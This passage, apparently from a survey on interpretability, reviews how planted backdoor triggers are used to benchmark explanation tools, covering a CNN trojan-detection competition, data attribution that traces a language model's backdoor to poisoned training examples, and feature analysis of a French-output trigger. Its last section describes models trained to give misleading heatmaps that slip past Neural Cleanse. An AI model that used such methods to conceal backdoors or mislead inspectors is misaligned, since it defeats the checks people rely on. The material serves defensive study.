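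TABOR's poor result is consistent with its success at detecting backdoors. In this study, the tools were given the target class and had to produce a pattern a person could recognize, whereas a detector can flag the right class even if its pattern looks like noise. The patches were also 64 by 64 pixels and appeared anywhere in the image, while TABOR's designers had assumed simple shapes in a corner. Casper and colleagues reproduced TABOR's original results on small triggers and adjusted its settings for the larger ones.

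They caution that 12 triggers and one multiple-choice format are a narrow basis for judging a tool. Planted triggers may also be easier to find than ordinary faults, because models learn them unusually strongly.

### The 2024 competition

*The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a follow-up competition with two challenges. The first was to beat the 49 percent record on the same 12 triggers. A team led by Yun did so by training an image generator to produce patches that cause the wrong label without resembling the target class. The TrojAI test team took part in this competition.

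The second challenge was to identify, by any means, four secret triggers, all natural objects. They were a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Two of the five entries named all four, two named three, and one named only the spoon.

Yun's team and Nicolson each gave one of the two complete answers. Nicolson's method, TextCAVs, returns words instead of pictures. It measures how sensitive a class's score is to a concept such as "carrot", then ranks concepts by how much more sensitive the suspect model is than an ordinary ImageNet model. Yun's team also used differences between the suspect model and clean ones. An inspector can do the same if a trustworthy model for the same classes exists, as it does for ImageNet. Without one, an expert has to filter out the concepts TextCAVs returns that naturally belong to the class.

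Together, the two studies found several tools that help people identify patches and natural objects. People still couldn't identify styles, either because current tools can't depict them or because people can't recognize them in the results.

### Tracing a backdoor to training data and internal features

Recent studies use planted triggers to test other kinds of explanation, including those that trace a prediction to the training examples behind it. *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* (2026) gives each CIFAR-10 class its own small trigger, planted in 50 training images. Given a triggered test image, a method should retrieve the poisoned images of the same original class. The paper's method did so almost perfectly.

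The correct answer is clearer here because the experimenter has a complete list of the poisoned images. The earlier objection still applies, though less strongly, because a model might have learned the backdoor from only some of them. An experimenter can check this by removing the retrieved examples from the training data, the counterpart of restoring pixels. *Which Influence Are We Estimating?* (2026) does this for a language model whose backdoor worked 80.9 percent of the time. Removing the 10 percent of examples that the best method ranked highest reduced the backdoor's success rate to about 5 percent, with little effect on clean accuracy.

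That result depended on which quantity was traced. A method called TracIn had an average precision of 0.872 when it traced the model's score for the answer, but 0.481 when it traced the training loss on the response.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) examines features inside language models with a planted trigger linked to French output. It ranks the features by an estimate of how much removing each one would change the model's preference for French over English. In late layers, a feature can rank high because it helps produce French words, even if changing it does not control the backdoor. The paper therefore treats these rankings only as supporting evidence, alongside experiments that remove or alter the features. A heatmap needs the same kind of check, because a pixel's high score only predicts what would happen if the pixel changed.

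### Models trained to mislead

In all these tests, the experimenters trained the model to misclassify triggered images but not to hide why. A dishonest supplier might train it to do both. *Backdoor Attacks on the DNN Interpretation System* (Fang and Choromanska, 2020) showed that someone who controls the training can make a model produce misleading heatmaps for chosen images while its predictions stay normal. The paper reports that Neural Cleanse and three other defences did not reveal the manipulation. Neural Cleanse missed it because it looks for triggers that change the predicted label, and this attack leaves the label unchanged.

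An inspector therefore can't treat a heatmap as independent evidence about a model from an untrusted source. A map that highlights the traffic sign but not the sticker does not rule out the sticker as a trigger. The inspector should cover or replace the sticker, see whether the label changes, and repeat the test with several fills. Editing regions that the map did not highlight also helps, since a misleading map would direct attention away from them.

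A deletion mask already includes part of this check. Fang and Choromanska tested three heatmap methods and no learned masks, so their results don't show how easily a supplier could mislead a mask search. A supplier who knew the fill could try to train the model's response to it, which is another reason to test the finished mask with a fill the search didn't use.
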